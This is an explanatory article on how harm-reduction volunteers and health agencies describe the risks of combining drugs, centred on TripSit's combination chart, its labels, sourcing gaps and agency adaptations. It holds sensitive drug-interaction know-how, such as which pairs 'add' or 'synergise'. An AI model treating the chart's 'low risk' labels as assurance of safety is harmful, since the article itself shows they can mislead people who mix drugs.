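# How peer harm-reduction services give information about combining drugs, and what AI assistants can take from them

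## Why people ask about mixing drugs, and who answers them

Harm reduction aims to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. Needle programmes and drug consumption rooms are the familiar examples, but Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* also lists information on safer drug use. Much of that information is about what may happen when two or more drugs are in the body at once. For decades, people who mix drugs have got it largely from volunteers, through charts, drug-checking services, forums and live support, and some now ask AI chatbots.

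According to a 2017 article by Hawk and colleagues, excerpted in Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction and Risk Management*, harm reduction arose in the 1970s and 1980s in response to hepatitis B and HIV, with roots in the narcotic maintenance clinics of the early 1900s. The same collection reprints the principles of the National Harm Reduction Coalition, a US organisation. One principle is that people who use drugs are the main agents in reducing the harm and should be encouraged to share information with each other. Another is that harm reduction should not minimise or ignore the real danger. So a volunteer who tells a stranger that a combination could kill them is doing harm reduction just as much as one who hands out needles.

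A peer is someone, usually a volunteer, who gives support or information from their own experience of drug use. The systematic review *You are helping from the heart not just from the head* identifies openly drawing on that experience as the defining feature of peer support. *A qualitative exploration of harm reduction in practice by street-based peer outreach workers* shows that some peers have jobs and formal training, but many have neither.

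People who have combined two drugs can usefully describe how the combination feels, but their experience is poor evidence about rare disasters. Even taking the same pair twenty times without trouble is statistically compatible with a risk of about one in seven each time. The services worth studying therefore do more than pass on anecdotes.

### Why not ask a doctor?

For *Breaching Trust*, researchers interviewed 20 people who use drugs in a rural area. They had used an average of 4.6 different drugs in the previous 30 days, so questions about combinations were practical ones for them. They mentioned distance, transport and cost as reasons for staying away from medical care, but said the most formidable barriers were personal: stigma, inappropriate treatment, and fear of what would happen to them afterwards. In *Reducing drug harms requires all of us to act*, Shivaji (2026), a consultant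 at Public Health Scotland, also lists stigma and discrimination among the most significant barriers to seeking help.

Younger people's fears are more specific. Teenagers in the UK study *Adolescent attitudes to illicit drug use, education and support* were afraid of punishment, trouble with the authorities, and how their school or carers would react. In *Practitioners' perspectives on unintended effects of illicit drug use prevention public service announcements in Australia*, practitioners said a young person may avoid the family doctor in case a relative finds out.

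Shared experience gives peers an advantage. In *Perspectives of people who use drugs on implementing overdose response technologies*, people who use drugs said they felt understood by someone who had been through the same thing, and one said there was no need to explain everything from the beginning. The British teenagers also wanted to hear from professionals, provided the professionals did not judge them. These are small interview studies of why people avoid official help, and they do not measure how many ask a peer first.

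A quick answer probably matters too, though the interviews barely cover this. People often ask about mixing at night, when they have the drugs in front of them or have already taken them, and a doctor's surgery that is closed until Monday can't answer in time.

Official information can also be limited. *Medicines • Alcohol • Drugs*, a Public Health Agency leaflet for the public in Northern Ireland, advises against using illegal drugs at all but also gives advice for people who mix them anyway. That advice is explicitly general, and every pair the leaflet discusses at any length includes alcohol. A person who wants to know about combining two illegal drugs will mostly have to look elsewhere.

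### How one drug changes another

The simplest interaction is addition, in which similar drugs increase each other's harm. The Public Health Agency gives the example of alcohol and opioid painkillers, which are both depressants, drugs that slow brain activity and often breathing.

Two drugs have a synergistic effect when their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Benzodiazepines, sedatives such as diazepam, seldom stop a healthy adult's breathing on their own, but with an opioid they can suppress it far more than either drug's separate effect would suggest.

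"Sum" is a slipperier word than it looks. If a drug's effect climbs steeply as the amount rises, doubling the amount more than doubles the effect, and on a naive reading the drug is synergistic with itself. Pharmacologists have a standard way round this, called Loewe additivity. Let *A* be the amount of the first drug that would produce a given effect alone, and *B* the same for the second. If a mixture of *a* and *b* produces that effect, the drugs merely add when

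*a*/*A* + *b*/*B* = 1

and they are synergistic when the total is below 1, because the pair got there with less than addition would require. Nobody can do this calculation for street drugs of unknown strength, so "synergy" on a chart is usually a judgement and not a measurement. The distinction also matters less for safety than one might think. Two depressants that only add up can still kill.

Drugs can also oppose or mask each other's effects. Amphetamines and cocaine make drinkers feel more sober than they are, and the Public Health Agency warns that they may then drink more to feel drunk. The alcohol is still in their body, so if the stimulant wears off first, the sedation it was masking remains.

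Finally, one drug can change how the body breaks down another. When someone drinks alcohol and takes cocaine, part of the cocaine turns into cocaethylene, which the agency describes as more toxic than either drug alone. More commonly, a medicine blocks the liver enzymes that clear another drug. The HIV medicine ritonavir can do this with MDMA, which may then reach a dangerous level in the blood, and people couldn't guess this from how the two drugs feel.

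Two drugs can interact in several of these ways at once. When alcohol is combined with cocaine, one drug hides the other's effects and the body also breaks the drugs down differently, so even a well-chosen one-word warning leaves out a lot.

### Slowed breathing and serotonin toxicity

When carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, the brainstem makes the body breathe harder. Opioids blunt that response. Alcohol, benzodiazepines and other depressants can weaken it further, and they deepen unconsciousness, so the person does not wake or shift position when the airway closes. Blood oxygen falls, and if nobody steps in, the heart eventually stops. According to the Public Health Agency, alcohol and heroin together also impair the gag reflex, so someone who vomits may choke. BBC's *Pregabalin named most in NI drug-related deaths* includes a warning that pregabalin, a medicine for epilepsy and nerve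 pain, can cause breathing problems, especially with alcohol or sedating street drugs.

A friend in the room can mistake all this for heavy sleep, and the person in danger is the least able to notice it. Naloxone, the standard antidote for opioids, is still worth giving when an opioid may be involved, but it does not reverse the effects of alcohol or benzodiazepines. The agency says to call 999 immediately at any worrying symptom and to be honest about what the person has taken.

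Serotonin toxicity usually looks different. It is a dangerous reaction to too much activity of serotonin, a chemical nerve cells use to signal to each other, and the usual cause is a combination of drugs that raise it. MDMA makes nerve cells release serotonin, many antidepressants slow its removal, and an older group of antidepressants, the monoamine oxidase inhibitors, stops the body breaking it down. The worst cases come from combining drugs that raise serotonin in different ways, and taking MDMA with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor can be fatal. The person may be agitated, sweating and shaking, with twitching or rigid muscles. In severe cases, body temperature rises dangerously and seizures can follow.

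Early on, these signs are easy to mistake for a stimulant's expected effects or a panic attack. Sorting drugs into "uppers" and "downers" does not reliably identify the risk either. For example, tramadol can slow breathing because it is an opioid, but it also raises serotonin.

### How many drug deaths involve more than one drug

The Public Health Agency's March 2025 leaflet states that three out of four drug-related deaths in Northern Ireland involve more than one drug, or drugs with alcohol. Newer figures support this. Northern Ireland's statistics agency, NISRA, counted 251 drug-related deaths registered in 2024, and 72.8% of the death certificates listed two or more drugs (*Drug-related and drug misuse deaths in Northern Ireland, 2024*, 2026). The share listing five or more was 21.9%, up from 12.7% in 2014. The share listing two or more was 53.0% in 2013, 68.2% in 2014 and 74.6% in 2023,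 so the size of the long-term rise depends heavily on the starting year.

The share is higher in Scotland, where National Records of Scotland found more than one drug implicated in 80% of the 1,017 drug misuse deaths in 2024. Deaths rose to 1,133 in 2025, according to its report *Drug-related deaths in Scotland, 2025* (2026), with opioids implicated in 881 and cocaine in 589. Those two counts add up to 337 more than the total, so opioids and cocaine were both implicated in at least 337 deaths, or about 30%.

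In Australia, UNSW researchers examined overdose deaths from 2020 to 2024 that involved at least one of several major drug classes, and found two or more classes in 73%. This count is stricter than Northern Ireland's because two opioids count as one class. The European Union's drugs agency (EUDA) gives no single percentage, partly because some countries supply little toxicology data, but it judges in *Drug-induced deaths* (2026) that most fatal overdoses involve more than one substance. *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Stimulants* (2025) reports that 43.1% of US overdose deaths between January 2021 and June 2024 involved both stimulants and opioids. The share involving any combination of drugs must be higher, because that figure leaves out pairs such as an opioid with a benzodiazepine.

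Figures like these are more likely to be too low than too high. The ONS, the national statistics office, had no specific substance recorded for 22.5% of the 5,519 drug-poisoning deaths registered in England and Wales in 2025. Some of those records contain only a phrase such as "multiple drug toxicity", which describes a combination without naming the drugs.

The "three in four" figure doesn't measure the risk of mixing, though, because that would require knowing how often people mix drugs and survive. In a group like the one in *Breaching Trust*, where using several drugs in a month is ordinary, many deaths would involve several drugs even if the combination had added no danger. The case that combinations add danger rests on the pharmacology, and the death figures show how often the question of whether mixing contributed comes up. The people who die are also not necessarily the people who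 read charts, as the average age in Scotland's drug deaths in 2025 was 46.

### Four kinds of service

A combination chart is a grid that gives each pair of drugs one risk label, such as "Caution" or "Dangerous". The best known comes from TripSit's volunteers. Drug checking services chemically test a person's own sample and explain the result to them. Drug checking began in the United States in the late 1960s. A 2017 review identified 31 services in 20 countries, according to a review by Maghsoudi and colleagues excerpted by Drug Policy Facts. On drug forums, people post questions and experiences, other members reply, and moderators decide what may stay up. Live support connects a person with a helper in real time, face to face, by phone or in a chat.

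Different harm-reduction services help with different questions. People use a combination chart to look up the drugs they believe they have, but drug checking can show that they have something else. People on a forum can consider the details of someone's situation, but their reply may come too late. Only live support lets a helper ask whether the person is still awake.

### What would count as evidence that any of this works

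Researchers have measured these services in very different ways, and it helps to arrange the measures as a ladder:

1. **Reach:** how many people saw the information or used the service.
2. **Intended behaviour:** what people say they will do after getting it.
3. **Reported behaviour:** what they later say they did.
4. **Observed behaviour:** what someone else saw them do, such as throwing a sample away.
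5. **Health outcome:** whether fewer people were poisoned, went to hospital or died.

Evidence that a service achieved one step, such as reaching people, does not show that it achieved the next, such as changing what they believe or do. A million page views may include students, journalists and repeat visits from one worried person, and a reader who understood the page may still not have believed it. Someone who tells a friendly volunteer that they will skip the second drug is sober and talking to a person they want to please. A few hours later, they may be intoxicated and with other people. Later survey reports depend on what people remember and who responds. Even when staff see someone discard a sample, that person may buy more.

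Selection bias is a problem at every level of evidence. People who look up a combination are probably more careful than people who don't, so they might come to less harm even if the information were useless. The information could also increase harm, even as a chart reaches more people, if a mild risk label persuades someone to try a combination they would otherwise have avoided.

Few studies follow people through to health outcomes. In their review of drug checking, the most studied of the four services, Maghsoudi and colleagues found only one study that linked what people intended to do with what then happened to their health.

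Part of the reason is that a single service's users have too few deaths each year to show whether it is saving lives. Australia recorded 7.3 drug-induced deaths per 100,000 people in 2024, according to UNSW. If a service had 10,000 regular users at ten times that risk, about seven of them would die in an average year. Preventing one in five of those deaths would save one or two lives a year, but chance alone commonly moves a count of seven by two or three.

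## The TripSit chart: how volunteers rate pairs of drugs

TripSit is a network of volunteers who help people through difficult drug experiences and publish information about how drugs act. Eric Hoftiezer, known online as Teknos, started it as a Reddit community on 26 September 2011, according to TripSit's *Contributor Orientation*, a guide for new volunteers. According to TripSit's *History*, he wanted people to be able to ask about drugs without fear of criticism. Reddit was too slow for anyone who needed immediate help, as The Daily Dot's *Meet Tripsit* also reports, so he added live chat the following year.

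TripSit's volunteers later made the combination chart with the team behind r/drugs, a Reddit forum, and released it in February 2014 after several months of work. In the announcement, TripSit (2014) cautioned that a pair marked green could still have overwhelming effects. Readers may take green to mean safe, and that problem has never fully gone away.

### What changed in 2015 and 2016

The chart was popular as a poster, and several harm-reduction groups put it up at festivals. After users sent in feedback, the volunteers released a second version in July 2015 and explained the changes in TripSit's *New Drug Combinations Release*.

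The main problem was the label "Unsafe", which covered both pairs that would probably only cause discomfort and pairs that could cause injury. This also made it a poor warning, because someone who had taken an "Unsafe" pair and only felt uncomfortable had some reason to ignore the label the next time. The volunteers split the category, using "Caution" for pairs where discomfort was the main concern and keeping "Unsafe" for pairs to avoid.

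The volunteers also wrote new notes explaining many of the ratings. A label alone doesn't show whether to worry about breathing or the heart. Where one row covers a whole class of drugs, such as opioids, the label also doesn't show which drugs in the class are worst, but the notes could list them.

Version 3, released in April 2016, was meant to make the grid easier to read. TripSit (2016) simplified its look and left out less common drugs such as PCP and aMT. Leaving out a drug removes a whole row of pairs, which makes the poster much less crowded but also removes the warnings in that row. For example, TripSit's database still rates aMT, a psychedelic with stimulant effects, as "Dangerous" with MDMA, but the version 3 poster doesn't include that rating. The volunteers kept such ratings on separate factsheets and described the chart as an "at-a-glance" reference that people shouldn't rely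 on alone.

Even the simpler version confused at least one person, who had picked up a chart at a festival and asked in the comments under TripSit's announcement why the drugs were different colours. A volunteer or another reader pointed out the key.

After that the grid changed little for years. By February 2025 the volunteers had acknowledged this and planned to add four drugs: diphenhydramine (a sedating antihistamine), mephedrone (a stimulant), pregabalin and lithium. The absence of pregabalin was a serious gap, because the BBC reported that it was the drug named most often in Northern Ireland's drug-related deaths.

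TripSit's *combogen* describes a program that draws the chart from a data file, so corrections to the file now appear automatically the next time the chart is drawn, though a poster printed in 2016 won't include them. TripSit lets anyone print and distribute the chart if they make no profit, keep the logo and don't change the data. The data must stay unchanged because the volunteers can't verify other people's edits.

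### Seven labels and two scales

TripSit defines the labels on the web version of the chart:

| Label | TripSit's definition |
|---|---|
| Low Risk & Synergy | The joint effect is "greater than the sum of its parts", and a bad reaction is unlikely "when used carefully" |
| Low Risk & No Synergy | The effects add up, and a bad reaction is unlikely beyond those ordinarily expected from the drugs |
| Low Risk & Decrease | The effects subtract from each other, and again a bad reaction is unlikely beyond the ordinary ones |
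| Caution | "Not usually physically harmful", but may cause discomfort or overstimulation; extreme use may damage health, and synergy may be unpredictable |
| Unsafe | "Considerable risk of physical harm"; avoid where possible |
| Dangerous | "Extremely harmful"; always avoid, because reactions are highly unpredictable and may cause death |
| Unknown | "Effects are unknown" |

Apart from "Unknown", these labels combine two scales. The first rates how much harm a pair may do, as low risk, caution, unsafe or dangerous. The second describes whether the drugs' joint effect is more than, equal to or less than the sum of their separate effects. TripSit uses the second scale only for low-risk pairs, so it has six labels instead of the 12 that combining the scales fully would give.

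So people see the word "synergy" only on the pairs where it matters least for their safety. Tramadol with a benzodiazepine is "Dangerous", and a reader has to open the note to learn that the two drugs may slow breathing synergistically. Someone who looks only at the grid could conclude that synergy is a pleasant interaction between fairly safe drugs.

"Low risk" is also easy to misread. For pairs whose effects add or subtract, it means only that the combination adds little to the dangers each drug already has. TripSit rates MDMA with opioids as "Low Risk & No Synergy", for example, but the opioid can still kill on its own. *Substances and substance combinations among accidental substance-related acute toxicity deaths* (Ahmad, Kakkar and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,902 deaths in Canada in 2016 and 2017. It found that fentanyl, a very strong opioid, contributed to 3,717 of them and was the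 only contributor in 19% of those 3,717.

"Unknown" has the opposite problem, since its definition gives a reader nothing to act on. Tony D'Agostino's *UK evidence-led drug information*, a tool for checking combinations, has a similar category called "Limited evidence", with a statement that this label never means low risk. TripSit's chart would be better with the same statement.

Professional databases rate different aspects of an interaction separately. Lexicomp, one of the interaction checkers compared in *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients*, rates each pair of medicines on what to do about the interaction (five levels), its severity (three levels) and the reliability of the evidence (four levels, from "Excellent" to "Poor"). TripSit doesn't rate the reliability of the evidence, so a "Dangerous" rating based on a series of deaths looks the same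 as one based on a volunteer's reasoning about receptors.

### Who can change a rating

Anyone with a free account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can propose a change to TripSit's ratings, which are kept there in a public repository. As of February 2025, TripSit asked contributors to edit the data file, describe the change and list their sources. The team gets an alert, reviews the proposal and merges it into the database. Anyone who is unsure can first discuss the change with volunteers on TripSit's Discord server.

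TripSit accepts no change without a reference to a reliable source, such as a university or US government website, the medical index PubMed, a book or a journal. That is better than nothing, but it limits where a claim can come from without setting a standard for the evidence, so a study in eight rats and a systematic review would both pass. The instructions also don't specify how many volunteers must agree, what training they need, or what to do when sources conflict.

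The rule does keep out changes based only on personal experience. In a comment under the version 3 announcement, one reader argued that combining caffeine with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor deserved a "Caution", because in their experience the inhibitor nearly doubled caffeine's effects. They may well have been right, and the pharmacology they cited is plausible, but they would now need a paper to support the change.

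Separately, the volunteers collect trip reports, which are users' accounts of what happened when they took something. They want reports for every pair on the chart and for the four planned drugs. TripSit's database cites these reports alongside the literature. For tramadol with pregabalin, the November 2026 copy lists ten sources, three of which are personal reports from Erowid, an older drug-information website. Judging by its title, one of those reports is about seizures after someone took this pair.

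This seems defensible. Experience is poor evidence that a pair is safe, for the reasons given earlier about rare disasters, but one credible account of a seizure is decent evidence that a seizure can happen. It would help if TripSit marked which kind of source it relied on.

New contributors also learn what TripSit calls its golden rule, that no information is always preferable to incorrect information. This is sensible for an encyclopedia entry but riskier on a safety chart, where a person who finds an empty square may take the lack of a warning as permission to combine the two drugs.

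### The evidence behind MDMA's labels

The database is public, so anyone can check how widely the sourcing rule has been applied. In the copy of MDMA's entry stored in June 2026, TripSit rates MDMA with 27 other drugs or classes of drugs. Ten of the pairs are "Caution", eight are "Low Risk & Synergy", five are "Dangerous", two are "Low Risk & Decrease", one is "Low Risk & No Synergy" and one is "Unsafe". None are "Unknown".

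A recount of what accompanies each label gives this:

| What accompanies the label | Number of pairs | Which pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A note and sources | 3 | Alcohol, amphetamines, lithium |
| Sources but no note | 1 | SSRIs, the most common kind of antidepressant |
| A note but no sources | 11 | Cocaine and caffeine, among others |
| Neither | 12 | Opioids and benzodiazepines, among others |

Two of the 12 unexplained labels are "Dangerous", one for aMT and the other for dextromethorphan, a cough medicine. The dextromethorphan warning is almost certainly right, because that drug slows the removal of serotonin and MDMA releases it, but a reader would have to know this reason already.

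More worryingly, six of the 12 are rated "Low Risk & Synergy", the most inviting label on the chart. These six have no explanation and no source of their own. The only other two pairs with that label have notes but no sources. If a volunteer got one of the six wrong, an outsider would have no reasoning to check.

In *Evaluation of drug information resources for interactions between therapeutic drugs*, Beckett, Martin and colleagues (2020) assessed seven professional references on interactions between medicines and drugs of abuse. They checked whether each entry was complete by looking for the mechanism, clinical effects and severity, among other things. TripSit's 27 labels for MDMA combinations all indicate severity, but 13 have no text about mechanism or effects.

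The sources TripSit does cite vary a lot. For alcohol, it cites a study in rats, experiments in people and a systematic review. For lithium, it cites four papers about lithium's receptors or about lithium and antidepressants, and none of their titles mentions MDMA. TripSit is therefore reasoning by analogy when it notes a "High risk of serotonin syndrome" (another name for serotonin toxicity). The analogy is reasonable, but readers can't tell from the label that TripSit is using one.

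The entry also ends with a general list of 39 sources, or 36 without repeats. Most are about MDMA alone, and many concern damage to nerve cells. Some cover particular pairs, such as MDMA with cocaine or GHB, so the volunteers may have read about some of the pairs that have no sources of their own. But the entry doesn't link any paper in the list to a label.

Two papers on the list seem to conflict with the chart's labels. One paper's title describes serotonin syndrome as "a neglected danger" to young people who take SSRIs and use ecstasy. That paper is listed twice, but the chart labels MDMA with SSRIs "Low Risk & Decrease". The other paper's title reports that LSD increased MDMA's toxicity, but the chart labels that pair "Low Risk & Synergy", with no note. The volunteers may have had good reasons to discount both papers, but they haven't written those reasons down.

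SSRIs are the more important case because so many people take them and other services flatly disagree with TripSit about combining them with MDMA. *To mix it is to risk it*, from New Zealand's drug alert service, High Alert, tells people not to mix antidepressants and MDMA under any circumstances. The trial evidence looks closer to TripSit's view. According to Chacruna's *Risks of Serotonin Syndrome when Combining Psychedelics with Antidepressants*, SSRIs reduced MDMA's effects in clinical trials, and the risk of serotonin toxicity appeared relatively low. A good explanation is that MDMA enters nerve cells largely through the same transporter that SSRIs block.

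But those were controlled settings, where trial staff screen the participants, know what is in the capsule and measure each person's dose. Someone with a tablet from a stranger has none of these safeguards. The word "Decrease" also creates two risks. A person who feels little may take more, and a person who reads that their antidepressant will dull the drug may stop taking the antidepressant. D'Agostino warns against stopping or changing a prescribed medicine in order to take a recreational drug. TripSit lists three sources for this pair but no note. A note with a similar warning would probably do more good here than anywhere else in the entry.

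In the November 2026 copy, tramadol's entry has 30 labels. Only four have sources, and they are for the drugs the volunteers had planned to add: diphenhydramine, mephedrone, pregabalin and lithium. This suggests that the sourcing rule is working for new ratings, while most of the old ones haven't changed.

In the same entry, TripSit uses identical wording to warn about tramadol with alcohol and tramadol with nitrous oxide, saying that each drug deepens the other's sedation and the person may unexpectedly lose consciousness. Yet it rates the alcohol pair "Dangerous" and the nitrous oxide pair "Caution", which it defines as not usually physically harmful. The volunteers may have been thinking that nitrous oxide wears off quickly, but a person can also choke on vomit quickly, a risk they mention in that note.

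### What a grid of pairs cannot hold

Better sourcing wouldn't fix everything, because some of what decides the danger has no place in a grid of pairs at all.

Tramadol and its 30 partners make 31 entries, which can form 465 pairs but 4,495 trios, too many for volunteers to rate. TripSit's *Drug Combinations*, the current online checker, lets people select more than two drugs, but its database holds only pairs, so for three drugs it has only three pair ratings to use. The worst of these is a sensible minimum for the danger, but the actual danger can be greater, because three depressants can stop someone's breathing at amounts where any two of them would not.

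More than one substance contributed to 70% of the deaths in Ahmad and colleagues' data, and the combinations recorded in British Columbia included as many as six. The researchers used TripSit's labels to colour a graph of the deadliest combinations, and warned readers that the colours reflected the types of drug in a combination, not how many it contained.

People also forget what they have already taken. Refinery29's article on the chart suggested that benzodiazepines seemed a safe way to calm down during a stressful MDMA experience. It then added the more important point that they can be deadly with alcohol, and that readers should think back to whether they had wine with dinner. There are other reasons to doubt this use of benzodiazepines. BMJ Group describes a study of "trip-killers", drugs that Reddit users recommend to one another for ending a bad trip. The researchers were concerned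 about the popularity of benzodiazepines because of the risks of addiction and slowed breathing. The chart's "Low Risk & Decrease" rating conveys neither risk.

The grid can't show amounts either. In the 2015 announcement, TripSit said its ratings applied to a "regular dose" of each drug, but people who buy illegal drugs rarely know how strong the drugs are. Raw Story's *Here are 20 drug combinations that you should absolutely avoid* (2016) reproduced only the "Dangerous" pairs and reminded readers that buyers often can't know which substance they have.

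Order and timing also affect the risk, as TripSit's volunteers acknowledge in their notes. They explain that the risk from MDMA and MXE, a drug related to ketamine, depends on whether people take the two together. The chart has one square for the pair, so the label is the same either way. Some medicines also stay in the body well after the last tablet, and a person who has stopped taking one may not think to look it up.

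The chart also leaves out the person's own health and many prescribed medicines. None of MDMA's 27 labels covers ritonavir, the HIV medicine that can raise MDMA to dangerous levels, or any heart medicine. *Questions on Medicines, Alcohol, and Illicit Drug Interactions* analysed 197 interaction questions sent to a Finnish online service. Heart and blood pressure medicines were among the drugs mentioned most often, along with antidepressants, opioids and benzodiazepines. Over 18% of the people who gave their age were 56 or older. The chart covers mostly recreational drugs, so it can't answer many of these questions.

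Finally, a single row for a class of drugs hides differences within the class. The chart rates opioids with MDMA as low risk, but it rates tramadol, also an opioid, as "Dangerous" with MDMA because both drugs raise the risk of seizures. TripSit gives tramadol its own row, which works if the reader knows to look for it. Someone who knows only that they have "an opioid painkiller" will find the low-risk label. Pethidine, another opioid that raises serotonin, has no separate label in MDMA's entry.

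This also helps explain why, in Ahmad and colleagues' study, mixtures of opioids with methamphetamine, amphetamine or both accounted for three of the 20 leading causes of death in both years, although TripSit rated them only "Caution". These counts don't prove the label wrong, because they don't measure the risk of mixing, and fentanyl kills many people by itself. Still, one row has to cover both codeine and fentanyl, and "not usually physically harmful" is a very bad description of a mixture that contains fentanyl, regardless of how much risk the stimulant adds.

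### Does "Low Risk & Synergy" encourage people to mix?

Harm-reduction advice attracts criticism even when it is mostly warnings. PinkNews' *University criticised for publishing advice on how to prepare MDMA* (2018) reported that the University of Sheffield was criticised that year for web pages that told students never to inject alone and to avoid mixing drugs, but also gave guidance on preparing MDMA. TripSit's chart is much easier to criticise, because its volunteers use the "Low Risk & Synergy" rating to tell people which drugs make each other stronger without much added danger, which is close to a recommendation for somebody planning a night out.

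Some of the press coverage supports the critics. Happy Mag, an Australian music magazine, introduced version 3 by telling readers who might be thinking of taking a few different drugs at once that they were in luck, and praised the chart for showing how "compatible" drugs are. Refinery29 paraphrased low risk as "pretty safe". Psychedelic Times did reprint the warning that TripSit requires, including the statement that TripSit endorses none of the combinations. But when the site paraphrased the definitions, it moved "when used carefully" from the synergy label to the additive one, which removed the condition from the most tempting category.

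A chart that identifies synergy is also useful to people who combine drugs to improve the experience, whether or not they care about safety. *A structured review of reasons for ecstasy use and related behaviours* found five studies on why people combine ecstasy with other drugs. All the reasons were about improving the experience or softening the comedown, and the review lists benzodiazepines, ketamine and cannabis under both.

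TripSit's reply is that some people will mix drugs anyway. In *TripSit* (2014), written for the bulletin of MAPS, a psychedelic research organisation, Hoftiezer argued that anyone who wants to take a drug will find a way, even if they know nothing about its dangers, and that the lack of unbiased education makes this worse. If that is right, a source that only warns will lose the readers who most need it. Someone who has taken a pair several times without trouble, and then sees it marked as deadly, will probably stop believing the source about the pairs that really are deadly. *Young Adults' Pathways of Navigating Harms and Pleasure* (Murray, 2023) describes mixing as a balance between harm and pleasure, and it's hard to help people strike that balance while refusing to discuss the pleasure.

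The disagreement depends largely on who reads the chart. Ranking the options moves some readers who have already decided to mix drugs towards safer pairs, but a reassuring label could persuade undecided readers to mix. Suppose a "Dangerous" pair adds 50 times as much risk as a low-risk one. The chart would then do more good than harm as long as it drew fewer than about 50 people into a low-risk pair for every person it kept away from a dangerous one. That wide margin is the main reason to think the chart is worth having. But the 50 is invented, and nobody has measured how many people the chart draws into low-risk pairs or keeps away from dangerous ones.

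The reply is weaker as a defence of the word "synergy", because TripSit could label these pairs "Low Risk" without losing any credibility about danger. A better reason to keep the word is that synergy is itself a hazard, since someone who expects the two effects simply to add up may take too much. The volunteers recognised this in 2014, when they warned about green pairs that overwhelm people. On a green square, however, the word warns cautious readers but also makes the pair more appealing to eager ones. Showing the strength of the effect on a separate scale, for dangerous pairs as well, would keep the warning and remove much of that appeal.

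No published study seems to have measured whether the chart changes what people take. There is evidence of its reach, though. Festivals have displayed it, and The Level, a New Zealand drug-information site, recommends TripSit's checker. Grey Bruce Public Health's *Guide to Drug Combinations* (2023) adapts the chart for people in Ontario, and researchers have used it as an answer key for testing AI chatbots. Ahmad and colleagues compared its labels with data on deaths, which is a limited test of the ratings but not of their effect on readers.

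Information may not lead to caution. *Harm reduction behaviours and harm experiences of people who use 3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA)* surveyed 915 people in New Zealand who use MDMA, and 68.4% said they knew a moderate or large amount about harm reduction. Most of the protective habits in the survey were common. The exception was caution about mixing MDMA with alcohol, where answers were spread fairly evenly from "always" to "never". The survey didn't separate people who had seen TripSit's chart from people who hadn't, so it can't show whether the chart helps.

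Researchers could start with an inexpensive test of the advertising objection. They could randomly show readers either "Low Risk & Synergy" or just "Low Risk" for the same pair of drugs and ask what they would do. This would measure only intentions, but TripSit could change the label within a day if "Synergy" made readers more inclined to combine the drugs.

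## How public health agencies reused or rewrote the chart

Other organisations have already changed TripSit's wording. Health agencies and drug charities in Ontario, New Zealand, Northern Ireland and Australia made different choices about whether to print the volunteers' grid, link to it or write something else. They also disagree about at least one common combination, MDMA with SSRI antidepressants.

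### A shorter grid in Ontario

Grey Bruce Public Health, a local health unit, stayed closest to the original. It kept the grid but cut it to 11 drugs or classes of drugs, which make 55 pairs. It also kept TripSit's disclaimer, which tells readers to do more research before relying on the chart, and added a helpline number and a link for finding free naloxone. SSRIs are the only antidepressants left on the sheet, so it lacks an important warning about monoamine oxidase inhibitors, older antidepressants that can be fatal with MDMA.

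The staff also reworded the labels. "Synergy" became "Increase Effect", which is plainer and probably less tempting. The warnings became "Caution: Some Risk", "Unsafe: High Risk" and "Dangerous: Very High Risk", which makes their order obvious. But changing "No Synergy" to "No Effect" was a mistake. TripSit uses "No Synergy" for drugs whose effects add up, including MDMA with opioids, and someone who sees "No Effect" could reasonably conclude that the second drug does nothing. TripSit's rule against changing the chart's data wouldn't prevent this, because rewording the key changes what a rating means without changing any square's rating.

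Copies also go out of date. TripSit now rates MDMA with amphetamines "Caution", but the Ontario sheet gives that pair a different label.

### Rules in New Zealand, a shortlist in Northern Ireland

The Level, a site run by the New Zealand Drug Foundation, links to TripSit's checker for most drugs and WebMD's for medicines instead of publishing its own grid. It then explains mixing by type of drug: depressants together, stimulants together, drugs that raise serotonin, and depressants with stimulants. It advises people who mix depressants despite the warning to have a sober friend with them, and naloxone if they use opioids. If someone becomes unresponsive, the friend should put them in the recovery position and call an ambulance.

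Rules like these cover drugs that nobody has rated, and they work for three drugs as well as for two. But they can group together combinations that differ greatly in danger. The Level, for example, puts MDMA, SSRIs and monoamine oxidase inhibitors in one list of drugs to avoid combining. A reader who follows the link to TripSit will find MDMA with SSRIs under "Low Risk & Decrease", and The Level doesn't explain the conflict.

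Northern Ireland's Public Health Agency warns about mixing drugs in a leaflet that has no grid and doesn't use TripSit's labels. The agency explains why mixing is dangerous, then lists five "especially risky" mixtures: cocaine with alcohol, and opioids with alcohol, gabapentinoids (such as pregabalin), "downers" (such as benzodiazepines) or other opioids. It advises people to drink only in moderation and avoid illegal drugs altogether, but tells those who mix anyway to have someone they trust with them and to avoid taking more drugs to help them come down.

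A list of five is short enough to remember, and it includes pregabalin and the combining of two opioids, which grids handle badly. TripSit's chart left out pregabalin for years, and the Ontario sheet prints only the word "Opioids" in the cell where the opioid row and column meet. But readers may assume that any pair missing from the shortlist is less dangerous, and it omits MDMA with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor.

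### Higher, lower and unknown risk in Australia

Australia's Alcohol and Drug Foundation, a charity, organises its guide *Can I mix antidepressants or anxiety medications with alcohol and other drugs?* (2025) by the medicine a person already takes. The guide covers four groups of antidepressants, plus benzodiazepines. For each group, it sorts other drugs into "higher", "lower" and "unknown" risk, usually with a sentence about the harm and a numbered reference. It tells readers to talk to a doctor or pharmacist or ring a medicines phone line, and lists the symptoms that call for an ambulance. The Victorian Poison Information Centre reviewed the text. The guide leaves out pairs of recreational drugs, such as MDMA with cocaine, which make up most of TripSit's chart.

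Readers can check the claims against the references, which vary in quality. They range from clinical trials and systematic reviews to a treatment centre's web page on mixing benzodiazepines with cocaine. The foundation also cites TripSit on alcohol with SSRIs and on several pairs involving monoamine oxidase inhibitors, although it contradicts TripSit on MDMA with SSRIs.

### How Liverpool rates HIV medicines

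The University of Liverpool has run a checker for interactions with HIV medicines since 1999, mainly for health professionals. *How the Site Has Changed and the Best Way for Nurses* (Hodge, 2026) reports 46,854 unique monthly users. The checker's funders include Gilead and ViiV, which make HIV medicines, so it helps that an independent expert committee oversees the programme (HIV Drug Interactions, *Program Steering Committee*).

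Each pair of drugs gets a colour. Green means the team expects no interaction, yellow means a weak one is possible, amber means an interaction may need monitoring or a change of dose, and red means the drugs should not be combined. HIV Drug Interactions added yellow after the other three, for weak interactions that probably need no action but that a professional should know about. By November 2017, the team had reassessed all the other medicines on the site under the new system.

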